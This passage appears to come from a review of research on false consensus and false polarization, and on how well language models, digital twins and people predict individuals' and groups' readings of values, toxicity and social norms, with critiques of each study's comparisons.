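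Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, found that 65% of participants would have predicted other people's attitudes more accurately if they had relied more on their own. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student in their graduate school, or their own spouse. Hoch then calculated how much weight each participant should have given to their own attitudes. Of those predicting consumers, 63% gave their own attitudes too much weight, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting spouses. Relying more on their own attitudes would often have helped even people who overestimated agreement, because they had trouble finding and using other information about the target.

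Dawes adds that the business students in this study tended to give the opposite answers from the consumers, so their own attitudes were a misleading guide. In a later study that Dawes describes, students in Oregon predicted how most Berkeley students had answered a personality questionnaire. They tended to be right when they predicted the answer they had given themselves, but their predictions had no accuracy when they expected the majority to differ from them. Similarly, when the couples studied by Eyal and colleagues moved away from their own opinions, they did not reliably get closer to their partner's.

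People with unusual views should project less than people with typical ones, but to do so they would have to know their views are unusual. In the study with 40 personality statements, Krueger and Clement found no relation between how typical a student's answers were and how much that student projected.

### The same words, different meanings

People can also overestimate agreement because they understand a question differently from others, which Ross and colleagues suggest is one cause of false consensus. To decide about the supermarket commercial, students had to imagine the interviewer and the setting. A student who pictured a pushy interviewer might refuse and expect others to refuse too, without realizing that those others may have pictured a friendlier one.

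Experiments in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) support this explanation. The effect was larger for questions that left more room for interpretation, and larger for a general version of a question than for a specific one. People who made different choices also tended to have understood the options differently. When the researchers led people to understand the options in the same way, they tended to make the same choices. Asking whether a policy is "fair" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, so false consensus may be especially strong for value words.

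Courts face this problem when two parties disagree about a contract. In an 1864 English case, a buyer and a seller had agreed on cotton that would arrive from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name were making the journey, one in October and one in December, and the court decided that the parties had never made a contract. The ambiguity was easy to see once someone pointed out the second ship, but ambiguity is harder to see when each reader assumes their own understanding of a word is the normal one.

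Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, gave disputed insurance cases to laypeople and judges. Participants decided, for example, whether "pollution" caused an injury from sandblasting equipment, and whether a percussive force that damaged a building counted as "earth movement." They disagreed, and both laypeople and judges overestimated how many others shared their reading. A judge who makes this mistake may think an unclear term is clear, and so refuse to hear other evidence of what the parties meant or fail to apply the rule that unclear terms in an insurance policy favor the policyholder.

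In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 1,380 people and 25 insurance terms. In one case, a policy covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph." A strong wind drives waves from a lake into a house, and the waves damage the roof. Participants decided whether the policy covered this and estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them. On cases the researchers had designed to be controversial, participants overestimated agreement by 15.3 points on average.

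This figure alone does not show that people reasoned badly. A reader who knows only his or her own reading should expect two thirds of people to share it. If the researchers pick a case on which people are evenly split, that reader's estimate will be 17 points too high. Comparing cases gives stronger evidence of poor reasoning. When a reading was 10 points more common, people's estimates of agreement were only about 2 points higher. They could barely tell clear terms from disputed ones, and they slightly underestimated agreement on some clear cases. The researchers also misjudged some cases. They wrote one set in which they thought the policy plainly did not apply, but only 72% of the answers agreed.

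A judge usually has more information than these participants did. Solan and colleagues recommend that judges treat disagreement among other judges as evidence that a term is ambiguous. Under the formula for supporters and opponents, a judge who knows only his or her own reading should expect 67% of readers to share it. After learning that two other judges read the term differently, the judge should expect only 40% to share it.

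Even everyday nouns vary in meaning from person to person. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people how similar various things were and what features they had, and estimated from the answers that common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. People tended to believe, wrongly, that others shared their own variant. These findings are about common nouns, but people probably don't agree any more closely on the meaning of value words such as "fairness."

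Such differences can stay hidden for a long time. Solan and colleagues point out that everyone calls a table furniture, but people disagree about whether a lamp is. Similarly, two people may agree for years about what equality requires in familiar cases, and discover only in an unusual case that they mean different things by the word.

### Too much agreement within groups, too much disagreement between them

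People can also make the opposite mistake about another group. False polarization means overestimating how far apart two groups are. To measure it, researchers can ask people what share of each party supports a proposal and compare the estimates with the parties' own answers. If $A$ and $B$ are the true levels of support in the two parties, and $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are someone's estimates, then

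$$\text{perception gap}=|\hat A-\hat B|-|A-B|$$

A positive number means the person sees the parties as further apart than they are. The invented figures below show how someone can make this mistake and also overestimate agreement within a party. The person belongs to Party A and supports the proposal, and the parties are the same size.

| | Actual support | This person's estimate |
|---|---|---|
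| Party A | 60% | 80% |
| Party B | 40% | 20% |
| Distance between the parties | 20 points | 60 points |
| Both parties together | 50% | 50% |

The perception gap is 40 points. This person overestimates how united Party A is behind the proposal and how united Party B is against it. A survey with questions only about the population as a whole would show no error.

The choice of questions can make a perception gap look larger than it is. If only 5% of a party hold an extreme view, people who are unsure can overestimate that share by a lot but underestimate it by at most 5 points. They might make the same error about their own party. A study should therefore ask about both parties and include common views as well as rare ones.

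*Political Polarization Projection* (Van Boven, Judd and Sherman, 2012) found that people with more extreme partisan attitudes thought the country was more polarized. In its three studies, people estimated how others' political attitudes were distributed. One study used a nationally representative sample and concerned the 2008 US presidential election. The researchers call this pattern "polarization projection." A person can project the strength of an attitude without its direction, and assume that opponents feel just as strongly about the opposite view. The finding alone doesn't show that these people were wrong about the distance between the parties, which has to be measured from party members' own answers. Seeing the country as polarized could also make people more extreme.

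People may also project their opinions onto their own group more than onto others. In an earlier study that Krueger and Clement describe, participants projected too much onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto the other gender. If people treat political parties the same way, they will overestimate how much their own party agrees with them, but won't assume the same of the other party. For example, someone who supports a disability bill as a matter of equality might assume that all its supporters do so for that reason, when some simply want help for a relative. They might also assume that opponents don't see the bill as a matter of equality, when many do but object to the cost.

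These two mistakes need opposite corrections. If the person in the table hears that people agree with them less than they think and lowers both estimates by 20 points, the estimate for Party A becomes correct at 60%, but the estimate for Party B falls to 0%. If the person instead hears that people agree with them more than they think and raises both estimates by 20 points, the estimate for Party B becomes correct at 40%, but the estimate for Party A rises to 100%. Either way, the person still thinks the parties are 60 points apart. Telling the person that half the population supports the proposal would not help, because they already believe that. Only separate figures for each party would correct both mistakes.

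## Can a model predict one particular person's reading?

When predicting how someone else will read a post, people fall back on their own reading, while a model can draw on thousands of other people's readings and a few of that person's own. Epstein and colleagues built such a model, and their study is probably the closest test so far of whether a model can predict how one person reads values.

The researchers collected the posts by asking 281 Americans to install a browser extension that downloaded what X showed them, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out enough posts expressing the rarer values. Then 1,079 people each rated 30 posts for all 19 values. Together they rated 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post. Raters first had to complete a short training on the values and pass a test. They went through the values by group, and saw the individual values in a group only if they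 had marked the group as present in the post. Someone who skipped a group therefore gave 0 to every value in it, which may have made some disagreements look larger than they were.

### Twenty-five answers from each person

Epstein and colleagues adapted GPT-4o in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on 600 posts whose raters had agreed unusually well, using the average ratings as the correct answers. The resulting model predicts how raters in general read a post, so its prediction is the same for every reader.

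To adjust this prediction to one person, the researchers needed questions that people answer differently. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 ratings per person. The researchers subtracted the average from each rating, leaving each person's departures from it. They then used principal component analysis to find which departures tend to go together. For example, people who see unusually strong tradition in a Christmas greeting might also see unusually strong care in a post about a dead relative. The 25 strongest patterns accounted for 86% of the variation, but the share is high partly because 51 people can produce at most 50 patterns.

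For each of the 25 patterns, the researchers turned the pairing of post and value that carried the most weight into a question. In one question, raters judged how much "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects pleasure, and in another, how much the same post reflects novelty. All 1,079 raters answered the 25 questions after rating their posts.

The last step combines the person's answers with the fine-tuned model's ratings of a new post. For each value, Epstein and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of 500 decision trees whose predictions are averaged. Each tree sorts cases by simple tests, such as whether the fine-tuned model rated the post above 2 for tradition, or whether the person saw much excitement in a post about a lost cat coming home. Each path through a tree ends in a predicted rating.

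The researchers tested several predictors against individual raters' answers on 1,496 posts not used in training. The scores are rank correlations across the 19 values in a post, averaged over posts.

| Predictor | What it draws on | Correlation with one rater's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | The post and the value definitions | 0.165 |
| One other rater | That rater's own reading | 0.201 |
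| Average of the post's other raters | Their own readings | 0.260 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | The post, and training on average ratings of other posts | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o with random forests | The same, and the target's 25 answers | 0.334 |

### What the scores compare

Epstein and colleagues correctly conclude that people agree with the personalized model more than they agree with other people. But the study doesn't show that the model predicts people's readings better than other people can, because no rater tried to predict anyone else's answers. The figure of 0.201 measures how similar two people's own readings are, which is the score someone would get by assuming that the other person reads the post exactly as they do.

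People might do better if they were trying to predict another person's reading. Someone who saw a lot of humility in the post about hidden disabilities could lower their guess if they suspected that few others would see it. But the improvement could be small, because imagining another person's view did not reliably make participants more accurate in the experiments by Eyal and colleagues.

Most of the model's lead over another rater also doesn't depend on information about the target. The fine-tuned model leads by 0.093 without that information, and the personalized model leads by 0.133 with it, so about 70% of the lead was there before personalization. One rater's answers reflect that rater's quirks, which averaging reduces. Guessing 3 for everyone beat projection on the invented humility ratings for the same reason. Much of the model's success is therefore what Cronbach called stereotype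 accuracy, which here means accurately predicting the values people in general see in a post.

The remaining 0.040 may not come entirely from the 25 answers either. The forests were trained on individual ratings of 3,000 posts, compared with 600 for fine-tuning, and this extra data could have helped correct general errors in the fine-tuned model. Epstein and colleagues do not report results for forests trained without the 25 answers, which would show how much those answers contribute. They also rounded the average of the other raters to whole numbers. Rounding turns both 0.1 and 0.4 into 0, which removes differences that a rank correlation could have used. A forest's prediction is also an average but keeps those differences unless it is rounded, so the crowd may have been at a disadvantage.

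Another problem is that the researchers held out posts but not people, so the same raters appear in the training data and in the test. The forests aren't given raters' names, but 25 answers on a seven-point scale are enough to identify almost anyone. A forest could therefore learn how a particular rater tends to answer without learning what such answers indicate about people in general. The test shows that the method works on new posts for people whose ratings it has already trained on, but not that a newcomer could answer 25 questions and get equally good predictions.

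A correlation of 0.334 is low in absolute terms, but some of the gap between it and 1 is probably noise in the ratings. Raters might read the same post differently a month later, and Epstein and colleagues do not report how consistent individual raters were, so nobody knows how high the best possible predictor would score.

The study does contain evidence of something like projection. For eight of the 19 values tested, raters' own priorities helped predict what they saw: achievement, power over people, power through resources, freedom of thought, freedom of action, stimulation, personal security and the security of society. If there were no real relationship, about one of the 19 tests would come out positive by chance, so eight is hard to dismiss as chance. But the eight don't include care, humility or dependability, the three values on which individual raters differed most from the crowd.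 Knowing how humble someone wants to be may not help much in predicting how they read humility. The personalized model changed its ratings most for humility, but none of the 25 questions asks about humility, so it must have relied on the answers about other values.

In a fair contest, human predictors would see a target's 25 answers and then predict how that person rated new posts. The model would predict ratings by the same targets, none of whom had contributed to its training data. Both would be scored the same way and compared with the unrounded average of other raters. The human predictors should also get some practice with feedback, since the model learned from thousands of examples. If strangers lost to the model, the target's friends and partners could try, with and without a few minutes to ask the target about similar posts. Epstein and colleagues ran no such contest, so their study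 doesn't show whether the model or a person would predict better.

### Predicting people the model has never met

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) show why it matters whether the test includes new people. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Depending on the dataset, raters had judged how intimate, offensive, polite or positive a text was, or whether a chatbot conversation was safe. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or a unique ID number for each rater.

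When the test used new texts but familiar raters, the rater's number improved predictions a lot and demographic information improved them a little. With new raters, neither made a noticeable difference. A number gives the model no information about a rater it wasn't trained on, but age or education might have helped. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic information had mainly helped with raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data. The model may have used a description like "a 60-year-old Asian man with a doctorate" simply to identify one rater.

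The 25 answers in Epstein and colleagues' study could work as a name in the same way. But they are also about the task, and what a model learns from this kind of information does carry over to new people. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained a system on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. The system saw some of a new rater's judgments and predicted the rest. In another version, a language model first condensed these judgments into a short description of the rater's values, called a value profile, and a second model made predictions from the profile alone.

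Sorensen and colleagues measure how useful such information is by how much more probability the model gives to the rater's actual answer. For $N$ answers $y$ to texts $x$, the information is

$$I=\frac{1}{N}\sum\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{what the model knows about the rater})}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 without any information about the rater and 0.50 with the rater's earlier judgments. The judgments provide 0.32 bits of information. If a profile raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.47, it provides 0.23 bits and so preserves 72% of that information.

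On the four large datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech, chatbot safety and moral judgments, a rater's earlier judgments helped most. The best profiles preserved more than 70% of the information in them. Demographics added little except on political opinions, where party affiliation is a strong clue. For the opinion and safety datasets, sorting raters into just two types preserved more than half of the information, and eight types did about as well as a separate profile for each rater. Types worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments. If people's readings of values also fall into a few types, a few questions may be enough to place a new reader, but if the readings are more idiosyncratic, even 25 questions may miss most of the differences. Neither Orlikowski and colleagues nor Sorensen and colleagues asked people to make the same predictions.

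### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that answers questions as one particular person would, based on what that person has already told researchers. Twins usually have much more information about the person than Epstein and colleagues' model does, though less of it may be relevant to the question.

In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each, built an AI agent of each person from the interview, and had the agents answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes. People don't give exactly the same answers twice, so the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the agent matches 68%, the agent scores 0.85. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), agents scored 0.83 with the interview alone and 0.86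 with the interview and survey answers combined. Agents given only demographic facts scored 0.74.

Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions, some of them twice. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its digital twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. By this measure, the twins seem to predict a person's answers almost as well as that person's earlier answers do.

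Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that much of this accuracy comes from knowing how people in general answer each question. They compared language models with a baseline that gives everyone the average answer of the other participants. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. One of the four was a set of 19 experiments that *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) had already reported, in which twins' answers correlated with their targets' at only 0.20 on average. (This correlation is across people on one question. It can't be compared with the 0.201 between two raters, which is across values in one post.)

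Ahn and colleagues then asked what the twins were missing. They split person $p$'s answer to question $i$ into four parts:

$$x_{pi}=\mu_i+a_p+b_{pi}+e_{pi}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average answer to the question, and $a_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The term $b_{pi}$ is the stable part of this person's answer to this question that the first two terms don't account for, and $e_{pi}$ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. For value readings, $b_{pi}$ would include a rater's habit of seeing humility in posts about illness but not in posts about sport.

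Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, so the researchers could estimate the size of each part. General tendencies accounted for 6.4% of the differences between people on the same question, stable views on particular questions for 54.8%, and noise for 38.8%. The twins recovered only about a tenth of those stable views. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, so the information is fairly easy to get by asking.

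In the set of 19 experiments, the twins' predictions explained 4.4% of the differences between people. This fell to almost nothing when the researchers matched each twin with the wrong person, so the predictions did contain some information about the individual. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which stronger models have since replaced, did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on human answers made the spread of predictions more realistic but made the predictions for individuals worse. Predictor B made the same kind of error on the invented humility ratings.

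The average answer can be calculated only after people have answered the question. No one has rated a new post yet, so a model that can estimate its average reading is useful even if it knows nothing about individuals. Ahn and colleagues' baseline therefore shows that the twins added little knowledge of the person, but not that they are useless.

The models may also be using their information badly. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, explained 15.4% of the differences between people in Twin-2K-500 from the same records, compared with 5.3% for the twins. However, it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tried selecting which of a person's earlier answers to use for each prediction, instead of giving the model the whole survey. With GPT-5.4-nano, a small recent model, this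 raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57% to 62%. Some of that gain could again come from better guesses about the typical answer.

The relevance of the earlier information seems to matter more than the amount. On questions about support for policies, the twins recovered about a quarter of people's stable views, but on most other questions they recovered less than 1%. This favors Epstein and colleagues' approach, because people answering their 25 questions do exactly what the model has to predict. Five minutes of someone reading similar posts might be more useful for predicting how they will read a new one than a two-hour interview about their life.

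Jia and Sharma (2026) report less encouraging results in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They built personas of Dutch survey panel members from their answers before 2023, then tested how well the personas predicted later answers. The personas did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst on subjective questions, questions with very varied answers, and people with rare views. Value readings are subjective and vary a lot, and people with unusual readings are often the ones whose views others most need help predicting.

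### Against friends and partners

Several studies compare models with friends and partners, but they test judgments of personality rather than values, and they mostly rely on figures from other research for the comparison. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), seven models rated people's personalities from their spoken thoughts or daily video diaries. The ratings matched people's self-reports about as well as other people's descriptions usually do, or better. The average of all seven models' ratings did best, just as averaging improves the judgments of groups of people.

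The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what’s on your mind*, goes further and claims that the models often matched self-reports better than friends or family do. It also acknowledges that the researchers did not test the models against friends or family. The friends in the comparison took part in other studies and described other people. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* also draws its comparison from other studies of other people. It reports an average correlation of 0.42 between models' ratings of mental health problems and self-reports. In earlier reviews, the correlation for relatives, friends and clinicians was 0.43 to 0.45.

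Accuracy depends heavily on the text the model reads, and perhaps on the model itself. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, GPT-5 mini inferred the personalities of 518 people from interviews. The highest correlation between its inferences and a self-reported trait was 0.16, and several were close to zero or negative.

*Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* includes friends' ratings of people the models also rated. For 68 Facebook users, the friends' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.30 on average, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored in roughly the same range. But 68 people are too few to separate two similar scores, and the friends were not trying to predict the self-reports. A friend who disagreed with someone's description of himself as easygoing would score worse for answering honestly. Parker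 (2015), in *Michal Kosinski*, describes an older study in which computer judgments of personality matched those of spouses, so the claim that machines know people as well as their partners do is not new.

The newer paper *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* has the same gap as Epstein and colleagues' study, because its human participants weren't trying to predict anyone. GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Even in medicine, where relatives often have to decide what an unconscious patient would want, research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' wishes better or worse than relatives do, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

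### Tests with an answer key

Models often outscore people on tests of social understanding. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original studies.

In one test question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Alfonso is fictional, so the test's designers took the correct answer from a theory of which situations cause which emotions. In other tests, experts chose the answers. A high score shows that a model can identify what people typically feel, or what experts think they should do about it. A real Alfonso might feel regret because he had hoped for an apology,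 and a model that predicted this correctly would be marked wrong.

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe or intend, have the same limitation. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* that GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of these tests but did worse at recognizing a faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not realizing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't make this clear, which counted as wrong. When the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. Llama 2, a weaker model, beat people on the original questions, possibly because it tended to assume that characters didn't know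 things, which was always the correct answer on this test.

Strategic games don't need an answer key, because players have to predict an opponent's actual moves. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play against computer opponents that reasoned at different depths. GPT-5 did about as well as people in a game between an employee who may shirk and an employer who may inspect, and better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors. These games do test prediction, but the opponent is a program that follows a fixed rule and reacts to every move. A model that can work out such a rule over dozens of rounds may still be unable to tell whether Carla will see humility in a post she reads once.

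## Do models beat people at estimating what a group thinks?

How a group sees a post on average should be easier to predict than how one member sees it, because individual quirks largely cancel out. Most of the lead that Epstein and colleagues' model had over other raters came from information about averages, but no rater in that study tried to predict anything. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked both people and models to estimate what share of a group would call an online comment toxic.

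### Guessing for women, men and non-binary people

The 120 comments and most of the human answers come from *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025). On average, 55 women and 54 men in the United States gave their own opinion of each comment, on a five-step scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic." Amin and colleagues added 97 non-binary participants, who gave about 15 ratings of their own per comment. The correct answer for a group is the share of its members who chose "toxic" or "very toxic." This share is less certain for non-binary people than for women and men because fewer of them rated each comment.

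Other participants then estimated these shares. They saw a comment and a definition of toxicity, and chose a range such as 61–70%. The models received closely matching instructions and replied with a percentage. Neither the people nor the models saw any of the direct judgments.

For all three groups, a single answer from any of the three GPT models in the main comparison had a lower squared error than a single person's estimate. People's estimates varied a lot, and on average they underestimated how many would find a comment toxic. The models' estimates varied little, though some models' estimates were too high. People did worse when they predicted for a group they did not belong to, especially when women predicted men's judgments. But the models also beat people who predicted for their own group.

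Amin and colleagues found that one model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgments. That accuracy depends on how divided the women are. Suppose 60% of them call a comment toxic. One woman's answer, used as an estimate for the whole group, is either 100% or 0%, so its mean squared error is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. Averaging four women's answers lowers the error to 0.06, still a typical (root-mean-square) miss of 24 points. If 95% of women agree, four answers typically miss by 11 points. So the model replaces a very small survey. Anyone who can ask 20 women about the divided comment will typically miss by only 11 points and probably doesn't need the model.

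### Bias, scatter and shared mistakes

A model can beat one person and still lose to a group of people, because averaging removes some kinds of error and leaves others. Take one comment, and let $f$ be the true share of the group that finds it toxic. Predictor $i$ estimates

$$\hat f_i=f+b+r_i$$

Here $b$ is the bias, the average error that predictors of this kind make on this comment. The remainder $r_i$ averages zero and has variance $V$, which measures how much the estimates scatter. Two predictors' remainders correlate at $c$, which is above zero if, for example, both have read the same news stories. When $k$ predictors average their estimates, the bias stays the same. The variance of the average adds up $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances of size $cV$:

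$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[kV+k(k-1)cV\right]=cV+\frac{(1-c)V}{k}$$

Adding the squared bias gives the formula that Amin and colleagues use:

$$\text{mean squared error}=b^2+cV+\frac{(1-c)V}{k}$$

Only the last term shrinks as more predictors join.

Suppose people have a bias of 0.10, a variance of 0.06 and an error correlation of 0.1, while a model has a bias of 0.15 and a variance of 0.002.

| Who estimates | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
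|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.0700 | 26 points |
| Three people | 0.0340 | 18 points |
| The model, once | 0.0245 | 16 points |
| Seven people | 0.0237 | 15 points |
| The model, any number of times | 0.0225 at best | 15 points |
| A very large number of people | 0.0160 | 13 points |

The model estimates a group's view much better than one person does and slightly better than six people's combined estimates, but not as well as seven people's. Combining more of the model's own answers hardly helps, because nearly all of its error is bias, which combining doesn't remove. Nine people's combined estimates would be more accurate than any number of the model's answers combined.

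The bias in this formula is for a single comment, so a model can be inaccurate even if its biases average to zero across comments. For example, a model that guesses 15 points too high on half the comments and 15 points too low on the rest has an average bias of zero, but its squared bias on every comment is 0.0225.

When Amin and colleagues averaged more human predictions, the error fell quickly and then leveled off. They attribute this to bias and shared errors, but part of the leveling off comes from how they simulated groups. They had an average of 8.4 human predictions per comment for women, 7.6 for men and 3.5 for non-binary people. They formed groups of up to ten by sampling these with replacement, so one person could count several times. In the invented case, the error would level off at about 0.023 for groups drawn from eight people and about 0.030 for groups drawn from four, although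 the real limit is 0.016. This doesn't affect the comparison between the model and one person, but the study probably underestimates how accurate larger groups can be.

People's bias can come from whom they know and from how they turn that knowledge into a number. Suppose a group has two equally large communities, and 80% of the first and 40% of the second would call a comment toxic, so the true share is 60%. Someone who mostly knows the second community and gives it three quarters of the weight will estimate 50%. If this person also has a high tolerance for insults and subtracts another 10 points because the comment seems harmless, the total error is 20 points. The squared error is then 0.04, twice the sum of the squares of the two separate errors. If the person had added 10 points instead, the two errors would have canceled out and the estimate would have been correct.

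Amin and colleagues suggest that these two errors often bias people's estimates in the same direction, because people tend to know others like themselves and to assume that others think as they do. A model's errors come from separate stages of its training, so they are less likely to share a direction. People made poor predictions for other groups, which fits this account, but the researchers did not measure the two errors separately.

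They did compare models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. For Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, this training raised the average bias from about 1 point to 10 and cut the variance from 0.033 to 0.001. A single answer was more accurate after the training. Averaging many answers could erase that advantage, because it would remove much of the earlier version's scatter but none of the later version's bias.

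### Rare groups, and reasoning that goes astray

Amin and colleagues also tested models on conversations with chatbots. Each conversation had more than 100 judgments about whether the chatbot's last reply was safe. No people made predictions in this test. All 16 models became less accurate as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Error was also generally higher for less common groups, such as Black raters compared with White raters.

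Some of that increase may be noise in the correct answers, because a narrow group contains few of the 100 or so raters. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because several models became more accurate when the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those men with no more than a high school education. Amin and colleagues think that accuracy depends on how well the training data represent a group, and that young men may be well represented.

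Whether the model beat people on the toxicity task depended on which model was used. Detailed definitions of the toxicity levels generally helped OpenAI's open-weight models, while adding three worked examples made GPT-5.1 worse. Asking for the group's share directly, as Amin and colleagues did, probably also helps. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking directly generally predicts political opinions better than simulating a group's members one at a time, although simulation can do better when nearly everyone in the group agrees.

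Letting a model reason at length before it answers sometimes made its estimates worse. One comment contained the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH." The model Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment targets men and that non-binary people are not men, and it predicted that 42% of non-binary people would call the comment toxic, but 89% did. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, meaning that the model classifies the comment by a rule instead of estimating how many people would object. In the examples they read, the drift lowered the estimates. That helped Qwen3 8B, whose estimates without reasoning averaged 79% when the true average was 63%, but it hurt Qwen3 32B, which already averaged 61%.

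A predictor can also score well without knowing how groups differ. If men and non-binary people mostly agree, predicting the same share for both will produce a low error. Amin and colleagues therefore checked how well the predicted difference between the two groups' shares correlated with the true difference across comments. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 when people predicted for their own group, and they correctly predicted which group had the larger share on 68% of the comments. The correlation was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B, 0.07 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning, and 0.08 for GPT-5.1 with a lot of reasoning. Of the 19 models, only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close to human predictors.

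This human advantage did not extend to the other pairs. For women and men, people predicting for their own group scored 0.27, people predicting for the other groups scored 0.35, and the best model scored 0.34. These differences were too small to be reliable. For women and non-binary people, neither people nor models could predict the differences between the groups. Amin and colleagues conclude that these two groups largely agree, but with so few non-binary judgments, the test could easily miss real differences. Even if 63% of both groups objected to a comment, the measured shares would typically differ by 14 points by chance. This chance variation also lowers every score in the comparison of men and non-binary people, so 0.31 probably understates how well people did.

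In Cronbach's terms, the models were better at estimating the general level of the answers, while people were better at estimating one of the differences between groups. The differences matter more to someone who wants to know which posts two groups will read differently.

### Reading in church, kissing at the movies

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger lead for models, but from a less equal comparison. The study combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated how appropriate 50 of these were, on a scale from 0 to 9. Models were asked to estimate the average rating, whereas the participants had only given their own. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average,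 which was closer than any participant's ratings. When its estimates were rounded to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, it still beat 553 participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96% of participants, even after rounding.

However, the participants were giving their own judgments, and only the models were trying to predict the average. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that when people rate how appropriate something is, they mostly report a norm they believe others share. That is plausible for shouting in church, but less so for taking a selfie there, because a person may think it's fine while knowing that many others don't.

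A rough calculation suggests that GPT-4.5's result is less dramatic than "better than all 555 people" sounds. The researchers report a typical standard error of 0.32 for an average of about 40 ratings, which implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, one person's honest opinion will typically miss the average by about 1.6 points, however well that person knows what others think. On the same assumptions, the average of six randomly chosen people's opinions would come about as close as GPT-4.5 did, which is similar to the three to five judgments in the toxicity study.

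In 2026, a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, made the comparison fair by having people do the same task as the models. It had 320 people estimate the average ratings of the same 555 scenarios and compared their estimates with those of six models. The models clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme answers, treating a behavior as right or wrong even though their task was to estimate a population average. This leads to large errors when opinion is divided, since the average is then rarely at the end of the scale.

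*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) found less favorable results for models. The study asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up," and whether most other people would agree. Its score combines how often a respondent's own answer matched the majority's with how often the respondent correctly guessed the majority's answer. On this score, 25 of the 35 models fell below the median person, and the best model beat 64.5% of people.

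This conflicts with the norm studies less than it seems to. Half of the score rewards holding the majority view rather than predicting it. Many of the models were small or old, and the researchers took each answer from next-word probabilities, the method that worked worst for GPT-4 in tests by Meister and colleagues. The models' guesses about others also matched their own answers about 90% of the time, which resembles how people project their views onto others.

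Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?* describes a study closer to value reading, in which people and models looked for moral values in texts. It reports that the models on average ranked among the top quarter of human annotators. When a text had moral content, the average annotator missed it more than half of the time, and the models missed it less often. But if the aim is to predict how people read values, seeing no moral issue in a text doesn't count as a mistake.

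### Models make the same mistakes

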